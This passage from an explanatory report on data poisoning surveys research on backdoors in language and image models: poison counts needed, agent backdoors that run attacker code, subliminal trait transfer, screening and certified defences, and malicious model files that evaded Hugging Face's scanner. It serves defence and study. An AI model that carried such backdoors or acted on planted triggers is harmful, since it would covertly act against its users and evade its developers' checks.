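They also tested the switch to German on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

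More complicated behaviour seems to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) covers backdoors that make an AI agent use one of its software tools without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. This supports measuring poisoned data by number rather than percentage, but less strongly than the Llama experiment does, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Clean data also helped the attacker. Without enough of it, the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, which made the tampering easy to catch.

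Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more difficult attack, in which a backdoor makes an agent that works on a computer's command line download and run a program from the attacker's server. They poisoned the pretraining data, then trained the agent further on only clean data. With 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, a model with 4 billion weights produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 1.4% of the test prompts. With 20 times as much poison, the rate was 0.8%. The researchers attributed the drop to chance, since they ran each of these settings only once. With 200 times the original amount, the rate was 20%.

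An attack with ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiment nearly always failed. The comparison is a little unfair, because Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish attack before any further training. It is still evidence against assuming that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor an attacker might want.

Model size is the other open question. No model in these pretraining experiments had more than 13 billion weights, and the models in both 2026 follow-ups had at most 4 billion. Llama 3.1 405B is about thirty times larger than the largest model Souly and colleagues trained. Anthropic called it unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or holds for more harmful behaviour. The pattern may well continue in larger models, since the results up to 13 billion weights show no sign of a turning point, but that is an extrapolation.

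### How much survives later training

Before release, developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which sometimes removes the effect of the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the switch to German faded slowly. The speed depended on how the poison had been spread through the batches, but they had only three cases and did not try to explain the pattern. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

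Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Up to 100 of these examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. But the researchers could target the behaviour because they knew that the backdoor produced German. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted has to rely on the usual safety training, which may not cover it.

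Graf and colleagues studied something subtler than a backdoor. They planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the comments shifted that rate when they made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

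| Weights in the model | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining left all five models about equally biased, and instruction tuning removed most of the bias from the larger ones. The remaining shifts are small, and the test used only 20 unseen pairs of sentences for each pair of companies, so the difference between 4% and 14% probably means little. With less poison, pretraining shifted the largest model less, but a somewhat larger share of the shift remained after instruction tuning (18% when the poison was 0.01% of the tokens and 21% when it was 0.001%).

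Hu and colleagues found the opposite relation to size, with larger models more vulnerable. In one version of their attack, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, so that the victim's computer would supply it, much as in the coding assistant that Banerjee and Aarne imagined. With poison at 0.1% of the tokens, and after three stages of clean training, the agent with 600 million weights ran the malicious command on 13.1% of prompts, the one with 1.7 billion on 51.9% and the one with 4 billion on 92.7%, again counting the best of 32 attempts. The attack rarely worked before the first clean stage, because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Testing only the freshly pretrained model would therefore have led its maker to underestimate the danger.

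These results don't have to contradict each other. Graf and colleagues tracked a general leaning that could show up in any answer about the companies, while Hu and colleagues tracked a response to one particular cue. Ordinary clean examples seldom contain the attacker's cue, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but nobody has tested both kinds of poison on the same models, and the two studies cover mostly different model sizes. For now, a maker can't assume that a larger model is safer or more exposed after fine-tuning.

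### General damage does depend on the share

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on text containing gibberish or unexpected French. They compared each with a clean twin that had the same design and training schedule, and tested both on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

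Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C · ε^a.

C sets the overall size of the damage, and the exponent a sets how quickly it grows. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2^a, which is 2 if a is 1 and 4 if a is 2.

The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, although a simple argument gives an exponent of 2. Training on clean data ends near a minimum of the loss. A little poison moves the weights away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and if the loss is smooth there, it rises with the square of the distance. The researchers suggest that the measured exponents are fractional because a model learns much of what it knows from rare examples, and where clean examples are rare, a few poisoned ones can outweigh them.

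Halder and colleagues worked this out exactly for a much simpler model. For one assumed frequency of extreme examples, damage grows in proportion to ε^0.5 when clean data are scarce and to ε when they are plentiful. Cutting the poison to a hundredth would then cut the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. They acknowledge that applying this result to real language models depends on unproven assumptions. The measured values of a and C also changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so a model maker can't look up a safe percentage.

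More clean data does help against this kind of attack, though, because it reduces the poisoned share of the training data. It doesn't offer comparable protection against a backdoor, and a quality test won't reveal one either. Even when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, Hu and colleagues' largest models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean version.

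### Setting a tolerance

A maker should therefore set its tolerance for backdoors as a number of examples. Even a limit of 0.001% of the text would allow 2.6 million poisoned tokens in a training set of 260 billion. That is about 1,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, six times as many as their attack needed. In 10 trillion tokens, the same limit would allow nearly 60,000 such documents.

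Given current evidence, it is reasonable to assume that a few hundred poisoned documents in pretraining, or a few dozen poisoned examples in fine-tuning, can plant a simple backdoor however large the dataset is. The 100 documents that failed to plant a backdoor are not a safe limit, because that result covers only one backdoor and one way of writing the poison. Developers also should not tolerate more poisoned examples in the hope that later training will remove the backdoor.

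Because so few poisoned documents are enough, any check has to be very thorough. If 10,000 poisoned documents reach the filter and the maker wants fewer than 100 to pass, the filter has to catch more than 99% of them. Random inspection is hardly easier. To have a 95% chance of drawing even one of 250 poisoned documents, inspectors would have to read about 1.2% of the collection. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is three million documents out of 260 million, and they would still have to recognise the poisoned one. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples is small enough for people to read in full, and very few examples are needed to poison it, so reading it is probably the best use of a maker's inspection time.

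All of these counts come from language models, so the maker of a sign reader can't simply adopt them. The closest evidence for images is the LAION-400M experiment by Carlini and colleagues, in which the swapped pictures made up about 0.00025% of the collection.

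## Screening the data and training to tolerate what is missed

Some poisoned examples may get through however carefully a company collects its data. The company can search the data for them before it releases a model. It can also train the model in a way that limits the effect of any that remain.

Poisoned pictures are hard to find by searching the raw examples, because a sticker changes only a small patch of a photograph, while two ordinary photographs of stop signs differ in light, angle and background. In 2018, two research teams found that poisoned pictures are much easier to tell from clean ones by how a trained network represents them.

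### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

An image network works in layers, each of which turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. The numbers in the late layers reflect the features on which the network bases its answer, and researchers call them the picture's representation. In a network with a backdoor, the trigger settles the answer, so it has a strong effect on the representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a screening method:

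1. Train a network on the whole collection, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label, such as "speed limit", and record the representation R(x_i) of each.
3. Subtract the average representation R̄ from each of them, which leaves only the ways in which an example differs from the typical speed-limit sign.
4. Find the direction v in which these differences vary most. In mathematical terms, v is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.
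5. Give each example the score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)², which measures how far it lies from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. If at most m examples could be poisoned, remove 1.5 × m. Do the same for every label, then train a new network on what is left.

If stop signs with stickers are hiding among the speed-limit signs, the two groups have different average representations. The distance between the averages adds variation in one direction, and if it adds enough, v points towards the poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups when

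D² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where D is the distance between the averages, σ² limits the natural variation within each group and ε is the poisoned share of the label. For a share of 5%, D has to be about 11 times σ. For a share of 0.01%, it has to be about 245 times σ. The method can work with smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary. But the formula suggests that poison gets harder to find as its share falls, which is awkward, because the number of examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the collection.

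Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten categories. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, sometimes a single pixel. In most runs, the removal step left ten or fewer poisoned images. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but the retrained network gave the attacker's answer on only 2.0% of marked images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The method also discards good data. To catch 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each category, or up to 3,750 in all, although accuracy on clean images stayed at 92 to 93%.

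Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start from the representations of all examples with one label. They compress each representation to ten numbers and sort the examples into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. K-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the maker still has to decide whether either is suspicious. A quick check is to compare their sizes, since examples with a clean label tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30. A slower but more reliable check is to train a new network without one cluster and have it classify the pictures in that cluster. If it identifies most of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, the labels are probably false.

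In a version of the BadNets experiment that used pictures of stop signs with sticky notes on them, activation clustering found every poisoned sign and raised no false alarms. On handwritten digits, it sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. A person can also check the result by eye. When Chen and colleagues made a mosaic of the images in the suspicious "speed limit" cluster, it was full of stop signs with sticky notes.

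These conditions were easy because 10% to 33% of the examples with a given label were poisoned. Subtle triggers can also defeat the clustering. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the representations don't separate well when the trigger on a CIFAR-10 image is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues did catch single-pixel triggers, so the choice of statistical test seems to matter.

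Researchers are still working on both methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tries to improve spectral signatures for models that process program code. In its tests, every attack succeeded 100% of the time even when only 1% of the data was poisoned, and developers comparing models could have preferred a poisoned one. Neither method is easy to apply to pretraining a language model, because text from the web has no labels to group it by.

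### Checking medical answers against known facts

A false sentence in a well-written article contains no trigger that would reveal it. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular open collection of training text. Corrupting just 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medically harmful output, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works. The most popular open tests of medical models did not detect the poisoning.

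To filter out such text, a developer would have to recognise each false claim among billions of sentences. The team instead checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as relations between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their software compares the claims in an answer with these relations, almost in real time and on consumer hardware. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content that poisoned models produced.

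The usefulness of such a checker also depends on how often it flags correct answers. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 answers are harmful and that the checker wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would catch 92 harmful answers and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms, too many for doctors to take each one seriously. The approach also works only in fields whose facts somebody has already written down. It would not reveal a preference for one company or a backdoor that inserts flaws into code.

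### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Neither a content filter nor a human reviewer can catch the harmful part of training data if it doesn't appear in the content. Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The fine-tuning data doesn't mention cats, but the student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

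Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats acts like a steering vector, a fixed shift in the teacher's activations that also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student trained to imitate the numbers picks up a similar shift, and sometimes the love of cats with it. This fits the finding that the effect nearly vanished when the teacher and student were different models.

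Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it mainly with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. In one test, the original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Without the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 model mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers.

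Other researchers dispute that LoRA fully explains the effect. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, applied a steering vector directly to the teacher, which transferred biases more reliably and worked without LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the effect is usually absent when training changes all the weights freely. But they also produced it with explicit penalties that restrict how far the model changes, and more data made it stronger. These results suggest that the restriction matters more than LoRA itself, but companies that use LoRA because it is cheap still face the risk.

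The attacker also needs a lot of data. Demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Someone who can only post comments on web pages is unlikely to get that many into a fine-tuning set. A company that sells such sets could do it easily, and so could anyone who controls a model whose answers others train on.

### Phantom Transfer

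*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to ordinary text and to students built on a different model from the teacher. A teacher instructed to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, gave brief answers to a public set of 52,000 everyday requests. The researchers then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that another model judged favourable to it. The remaining answers, such as 59° for a temperature conversion, looked like data for training a model to be brief.

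To measure the effect, they asked each student 50 versions of "name your favourite …" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the instruction almost never did. The poisoned data had strong but uneven effects. When the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 and the target was Reagan, the student named him 96% of the time if it was Qwen3, 74% if it was Llama 3.1 and 6% if it was Gemma 4.

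The researchers gave the defender more help than any real defender would have. One filter was a language model that was told the target and how the attack worked. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A version given less information flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so a rate of 5.8% would hardly alert anyone. The same kind of filter caught every example of an older backdoor that relied on a conspicuous trigger word. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each defence.

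| Defence applied before training | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random 10% (for comparison) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Fully informed language model as filter | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model rewords every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
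| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the informed filter and from rewording as marginal. This understates the effect of rewording, which cut the rate by half or more for three of the four targets. But rewording failed for the United Kingdom, and a defender who doesn't know the target could not predict that failure.

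The two older methods did badly, but this was a hard test for them. Both look for a minority that differs from the rest, and here every example was poisoned. The researchers also took the representations from a separate language model, whereas Tran and colleagues took them from a network that had already learned the backdoor. The result shows that a company can't buy a dataset, run these methods on it and consider it clean. It is weaker evidence of how well they find a small amount of poison in otherwise good data.

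Nobody yet knows what carries the preference. The informed filter removed only a few answers, one of which advised party hosts to remember ice, bin liners and extension cords. "Bin liners" is British usage, and thousands of equally faint cues might add up. Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models learn similar associations between ways of writing and particular subjects. This would explain why the effect crosses from one model to another and often survives rewording. But they call one result confusing. When they used a steering vector to produce the teacher's answers, the preference transferred less well, even though those answers praised the target openly.

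The attack also has a practical limit, because the attacker has to supply much of the fine-tuning data. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered here rather than their number. A version with a trigger, in which mentions of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism, used a dataset that was half poisoned. Reading the whole dataset can expose a false label, but it may not expose these poisoned examples. They looked harmless to the researchers, who did not formally test human reviewers.

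Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to know where their data came from and to examine the model after training. Banerjee and Aarne similarly treat data auditing as one of four layers of defence, along with secure infrastructure, testing the model and monitoring it in use.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certified defence is a training method with a proof that up to a stated number of altered examples cannot change a given decision. It doesn't try to find the poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into k parts, train a separate small model on each, and let the models vote. They assign each example to a part using a hash function computed from that example alone. For pictures, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. An attacker who adds a picture therefore cannot move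 any other picture to a different part.

The proof is short. Count each inserted or deleted example as one alteration. It changes only one part, so it affects only one sub-model. At worst, that sub-model switches its vote from the winner, A, to the runner-up, B. A then has one vote fewer and B one more, so the gap between them shrinks by 2. If A has n_A votes and B has n_B, then after r alterations the gap is at least

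n_A − n_B − 2r.

A still wins if this number is positive. If it is zero, the outcome depends on the rule for ties, and Levine and Feizi choose the lower-numbered category.

Suppose that, of 250 sub-models classifying a sign, 160 vote "stop", 70 vote "speed limit" and 20 vote for something else. "Stop" leads by 90 votes. After 45 alterations, the count could be 115 to 115, so the system tolerates 45 if "stop" wins ties and 44 if it loses them. Changing an existing picture counts as two alterations, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part. The system therefore tolerates 22 changed pictures under either tie rule.

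The maker doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use this result. If the 160 votes come from sub-models trained on data that may contain poison, then by the same argument, removing up to 44 poisoned pictures would not have changed the answer. The proof also covers inputs that carry a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool a model trained on clean data, because if it did, the attacker wouldn't need any poison.

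Accuracy falls because each sub-model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of alterations at which the system is still guaranteed to classify half of the test images correctly.

| Data | Sub-models | Training images for each | Accuracy of the vote | Alterations tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |
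| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |

The method works well for digits, which a network can learn from very few examples. With 43 categories of traffic signs, each of the 100 sub-models had only about nine pictures per category, and accuracy collapsed. On CIFAR-10, 250 sub-models tolerated five alterations to the training data for a typical image, so a gap of 90 votes would be unusual there.

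Training takes somewhat longer with more parts, although each example is still used only once. In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 tests, training all the sub-models took about 75 minutes with 50 parts and 145 minutes with 250. The larger increase in computation comes after training, because the product has to run every sub-model for every decision, so a car using 50 parts would need to run 50 networks to read one sign.

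This defence works much better if only the labels could be wrong, as when a company takes its own photographs but hires people to label them. The sub-models can then share a network that learns general features from all the photographs without labels, and each uses its own part of the labels only for the final step. With 400 sub-models, this version classified 95.8% of the German signs correctly and, for a typical sign, tolerated 176 false labels in the training data. It also needs less computing in the car, because the car can run the shared network once and then 400 very simple classifiers. This is probably the most practical certified defence for the maker of a sign reader.

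*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example in several sub-models. There may not be much more to gain. If a sub-model needs n examples to be accurate, a collection of N examples supports only N/n sub-models, and the vote can tolerate at most half that number of alterations. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, methods of this kind are within a constant factor of the best possible when they use the most data-efficient way of learning.

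The same arithmetic shows why developers don't train large language models this way. Tolerating 250 inserted documents requires a lead of about 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 sub-models. A training set of 260 billion tokens would give each of them 520 million. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. All 500 would also have to vote on every token of every answer. A developer could instead split only the fine-tuning data and start every sub-model from the same base model, but the vote wouldn't protect against poison in that base model.

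### Learning from devices in the field

Some products keep learning after sale through federated learning. Each device trains a copy of the model on the data it has collected and sends the maker only the proposed changes to the weights. The maker combines these changes and distributes an updated model. Keeping the data on the device protects privacy, but it also prevents the maker from screening that data.

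The simplest way to combine the changes is to average them, which lets one device do unlimited damage. Suppose nine cars propose raising a certain weight by between 0.01 and 0.03, with an average of 0.02, and a tampered tenth car proposes 5. The average becomes

(9 × 0.02 + 5) / 10 = 0.518,

about 26 times what the honest cars wanted. The median, the middle value when all ten are in order, stays between 0.01 and 0.03. The trimmed mean does too. It discards the b highest and the b lowest proposals for each weight and averages the rest.

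The trimmed mean stays within the range of the honest proposals if at most b devices are malicious. If a malicious value remains after the maker discards the b highest, then that value and the b discarded ones make b + 1 values that are at least as high as it is. At most b of them are malicious, so at least one is honest, and the remaining value is no higher than that honest proposal. The same argument works at the low end. The median stays within the honest range if fewer than half of the devices are malicious.

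The guarantee only keeps the result within the range of honest values, and an attacker can work inside that range. If the tampered cars always propose values near its edge, they shift the result a little each round, and these shifts can add up over hundreds of rounds. A backdoor may not require any single weight to move suspiciously far. The number of malicious devices is also uncertain, because someone who can easily register fake devices may reach a majority.

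The median can also suppress useful learning. If only 5% of cars drive where a certain warning sign is common, the other 95% may send no change to the weights used to recognise it. The median change is then zero, and a trimmed mean that discards the top and bottom 5% gives the same result. The maker's software can't use these numbers to distinguish cars that have been tampered with from cars that have merely driven on unusual roads.

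Both methods also require the maker to compare the proposals of individual devices. Many designs for federated learning show the maker only the sum, because a device's proposal can reveal details of its owner's data. A maker who wants both protections has to compute the median or trimmed mean on encrypted proposals, which takes much more computation than a sum.

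## Accepting a model made by someone else

A company can screen only the data it trains on itself, but most products start from a base model that somebody else trained. A company that downloads one inherits the effects of data it has never seen. The BadNets experiment showed that retraining on clean pictures may not remove a backdoor.

Besides the weights, a model download usually includes a configuration file that describes the network's layers, and often includes program code for running the model. Many companies also add adapters, small files of extra weights that change how a base model behaves. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* points out that developers can swap adapters in and out while the model is in use, often without knowing who made them.

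A downloaded model that has been tampered with can run malicious software on the company's computers when it is loaded, or it can load safely and then give the answers an attacker wants. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* draws the same distinction and treats the first as an ordinary malware problem, which AI researchers made common by using insecure file formats.

### Model files that run programs

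The best known of these formats is pickle, a common way of saving data in Python, the language of most AI software. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved data. The instructions can include commands that start other programs or open network connections, so anyone who loads a pickled model runs any commands its publisher put in the file.

Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. At that rate, at most 1 in 2,500, a team that downloaded 50 models at random would have about a 2% chance (1 − 0.9996⁵⁰) of getting at least one malicious model. Popular models are probably safer than average, but JFrog counted only the malicious code it recognised. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, updated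 in July 2026, describes model files on the same site that installed remote-control software as soon as someone loaded them.

Hugging Face checks uploads with Picklescan, a program that searches pickle files for functions on a list of dangerous ones. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the site had not marked as unsafe. Both files began with code that connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the computer. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

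An unusual compression format probably kept Picklescan from reading the two files. ReversingLabs found a second weakness in how the scanner handled broken files. Both files were broken shortly after the malicious code, and Picklescan checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so a broken file produced an error but no warning. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, so it ran the malicious code before reaching the damage. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless file of its own.

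The attack was probably a trial run, since the models did not imitate popular ones and could not be opened with the standard loading function of PyTorch, the software they were meant for. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. But the tool's list of forbidden functions covers only those that somebody has thought of, and researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had already found others that could run code.

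The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file has a header, which gives the name, type and shape of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. This is much better than scanning, but converting an old pickle file requires loading it, and any malicious code can run then. SC Media also describes a weakness in Hugging Face's conversion service that could let malicious content into the changes the service proposed to other people's models.

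Safetensors doesn't cover code that comes with the weights. New designs often need code that the standard libraries don't yet include, so users have to run the publisher's code. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to do this. They also cite a study that counted more than 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms, none of which runs the code in isolation.

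Fine-tuning a model on a computer with no network connection would not always protect the buyer's data, because the model can leak it later in its answers. In tests by Li and colleagues, malicious model code made a language model memorise passwords and similar secrets from the buyer's fine-tuning data. An attacker could then extract them by sending questions to the finished product, with a success rate above 98%.

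### Weights that load safely and behave badly

A model stored in a safetensors file can still contain a backdoor. A 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT brought this risk to wide attention. Researchers at the French company Mithril Security altered GPT-J, an open language model, to give false answers to particular questions about history, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. They used the account name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to SC Media, the altered model passed benchmarks and answered normally in most contexts.

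Three years later, in July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear described how she had made a more dangerous model by tampering with an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download. She lectures on cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned the model to write JavaScript names in one style even when the user asked for another. She then trained it to write code with a flaw that lets outsiders run their own commands on the user's machine. Digital Trends reports that this took ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100, and that larger models were easier to poison.

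Her own account was a social-media post, which the French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes. Neither article names the model or reports how many prompts she tried, a success rate or a comparison with the original model. The comparison matters because coding models also write insecure code without tampering. The articles also don't make clear whether the flaw depended on a trigger. If it appeared in everything the model wrote, a competent reviewer would soon find it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the same month, argues that nobody can reliably detect such changes, but doesn't describe the experiment.

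Paxton-Fear's ten examples are fewer than the 20 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo, but she controlled the whole fine-tuning run and didn't have to get her examples past anyone. Her result is evidence that a doctored model is easy to make. An attacker would still have to persuade people to use it, and Semgrep knows of no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says a model attacked through cheap fine-tuning is unlikely ever to go into production. That claim is more convincing for a large developer's own releases than for a public library, where a small company may pick a stranger's variant because it has many downloads.

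### A backdoor that waits for the buyer

A base model can pass a buyer's tests on arrival and still contain a backdoor that works once the buyer has adapted the model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor for image models that the buyer adapts by prompt learning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less computation. The model's weights stay fixed, and the buyer's software learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border, that it adds to every picture so that the model can perform a new task. The backdoor responds only when a picture contains both the buyer's pattern and the attacker's trigger.

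In one test, the researchers tampered with ResNet50, a widely used image network, and then adapted it to sort small photographs into ten categories. With the trigger present, the adapted network labeled 98.7% of the pictures as cars, compared with 12.4% for an adapted clean network. The trigger had no measurable effect before adaptation, when the tampered and clean networks each gave the attacker's answer on 0.10% of pictures with the trigger.

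Some of the paper's figures on dormancy are hard to reconcile. Before adaptation, the clean and tampered versions of ResNet50 both misclassified 24.16% of marked pictures, but the tampered version misclassified about 28% of unmarked ones. Adding the mark, a white square in the corner, should not make a network more accurate. Somebody should repeat this measurement before anyone relies on it.

The attack also has practical limits. The attacker has to know roughly what the buyer will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with pictures of faces and the buyer's task was to recognise animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the adapted model was right on only 11.5% of ordinary pictures, so no buyer would have kept it. The experiments cover only image classifiers and prompt learning. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays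 hidden until you customize the model* says that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems, but reports that two of the six defences the team tried rated every tampered model as clean.

Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents also became dangerous mostly after further training on clean data. *On Trusting Semantic-Level Trust*, by dyb, summarises a 2025 paper by Simin Chen and colleagues on compiling a model, a routine conversion that makes it run faster. In that paper, compiling activated a backdoor that earlier checks had missed.

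A test result therefore applies only to the version that somebody tested. The maker has to test again after every adaptation, including fine-tuning, a new adapter, compression and conversion for the car's computer. These later tests have to include a search for triggers as well as a check of accuracy. BadBone's adapted network scored 91.0% on ordinary pictures, while the clean one scored 51.6%, because the attacker had already trained the network on similar pictures. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have chosen the one with the backdoor.

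### An acceptance procedure

The steps below are in the order in which a company should take them. Nobody should load the model before the sixth.

1. Download the model from the organisation that made it, and check the account name letter by letter. The original is a better choice than a stranger's compressed or fine-tuned copy. Stars and familiar-looking names are poor evidence, as PoisonGPT's missing letter showed.

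2. Choose one exact version, record its identifier and keep a copy. Software that always fetches the latest version may load a different file tomorrow. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog post, points out that a malicious variant is a new file, which can't affect a company that stays with the original release. This doesn't help if the original was already bad, and each update has to go through the whole procedure again.

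3. Accept weights only in safetensors or another format that cannot run code. If the publisher offers only a pickle file, convert it on a computer that has no passwords, customer data or network connection, and wipe that computer afterwards.

4. Refuse to run code from the model's repository. In Hugging Face's software, this means leaving the setting called "trust_remote_code" off. By Li and colleagues' count, that rules out nearly half of the top text models, so many companies will want exceptions. Somebody should then read the code and keep the copy they reviewed. Because Li and colleagues' malicious code also got past code audits, the company should remove passwords and other secrets from its fine-tuning data as well.

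5. Compute the hash of every file, including the configuration and any code, and compare it with the publisher's. The publisher's value should come from somewhere other than the download page, since an intruder who can replace a file there can probably replace the hash beside it. A digital signature would be stronger evidence, but most models come without one, according to the software-security organisation OWASP, which SC Media quotes.

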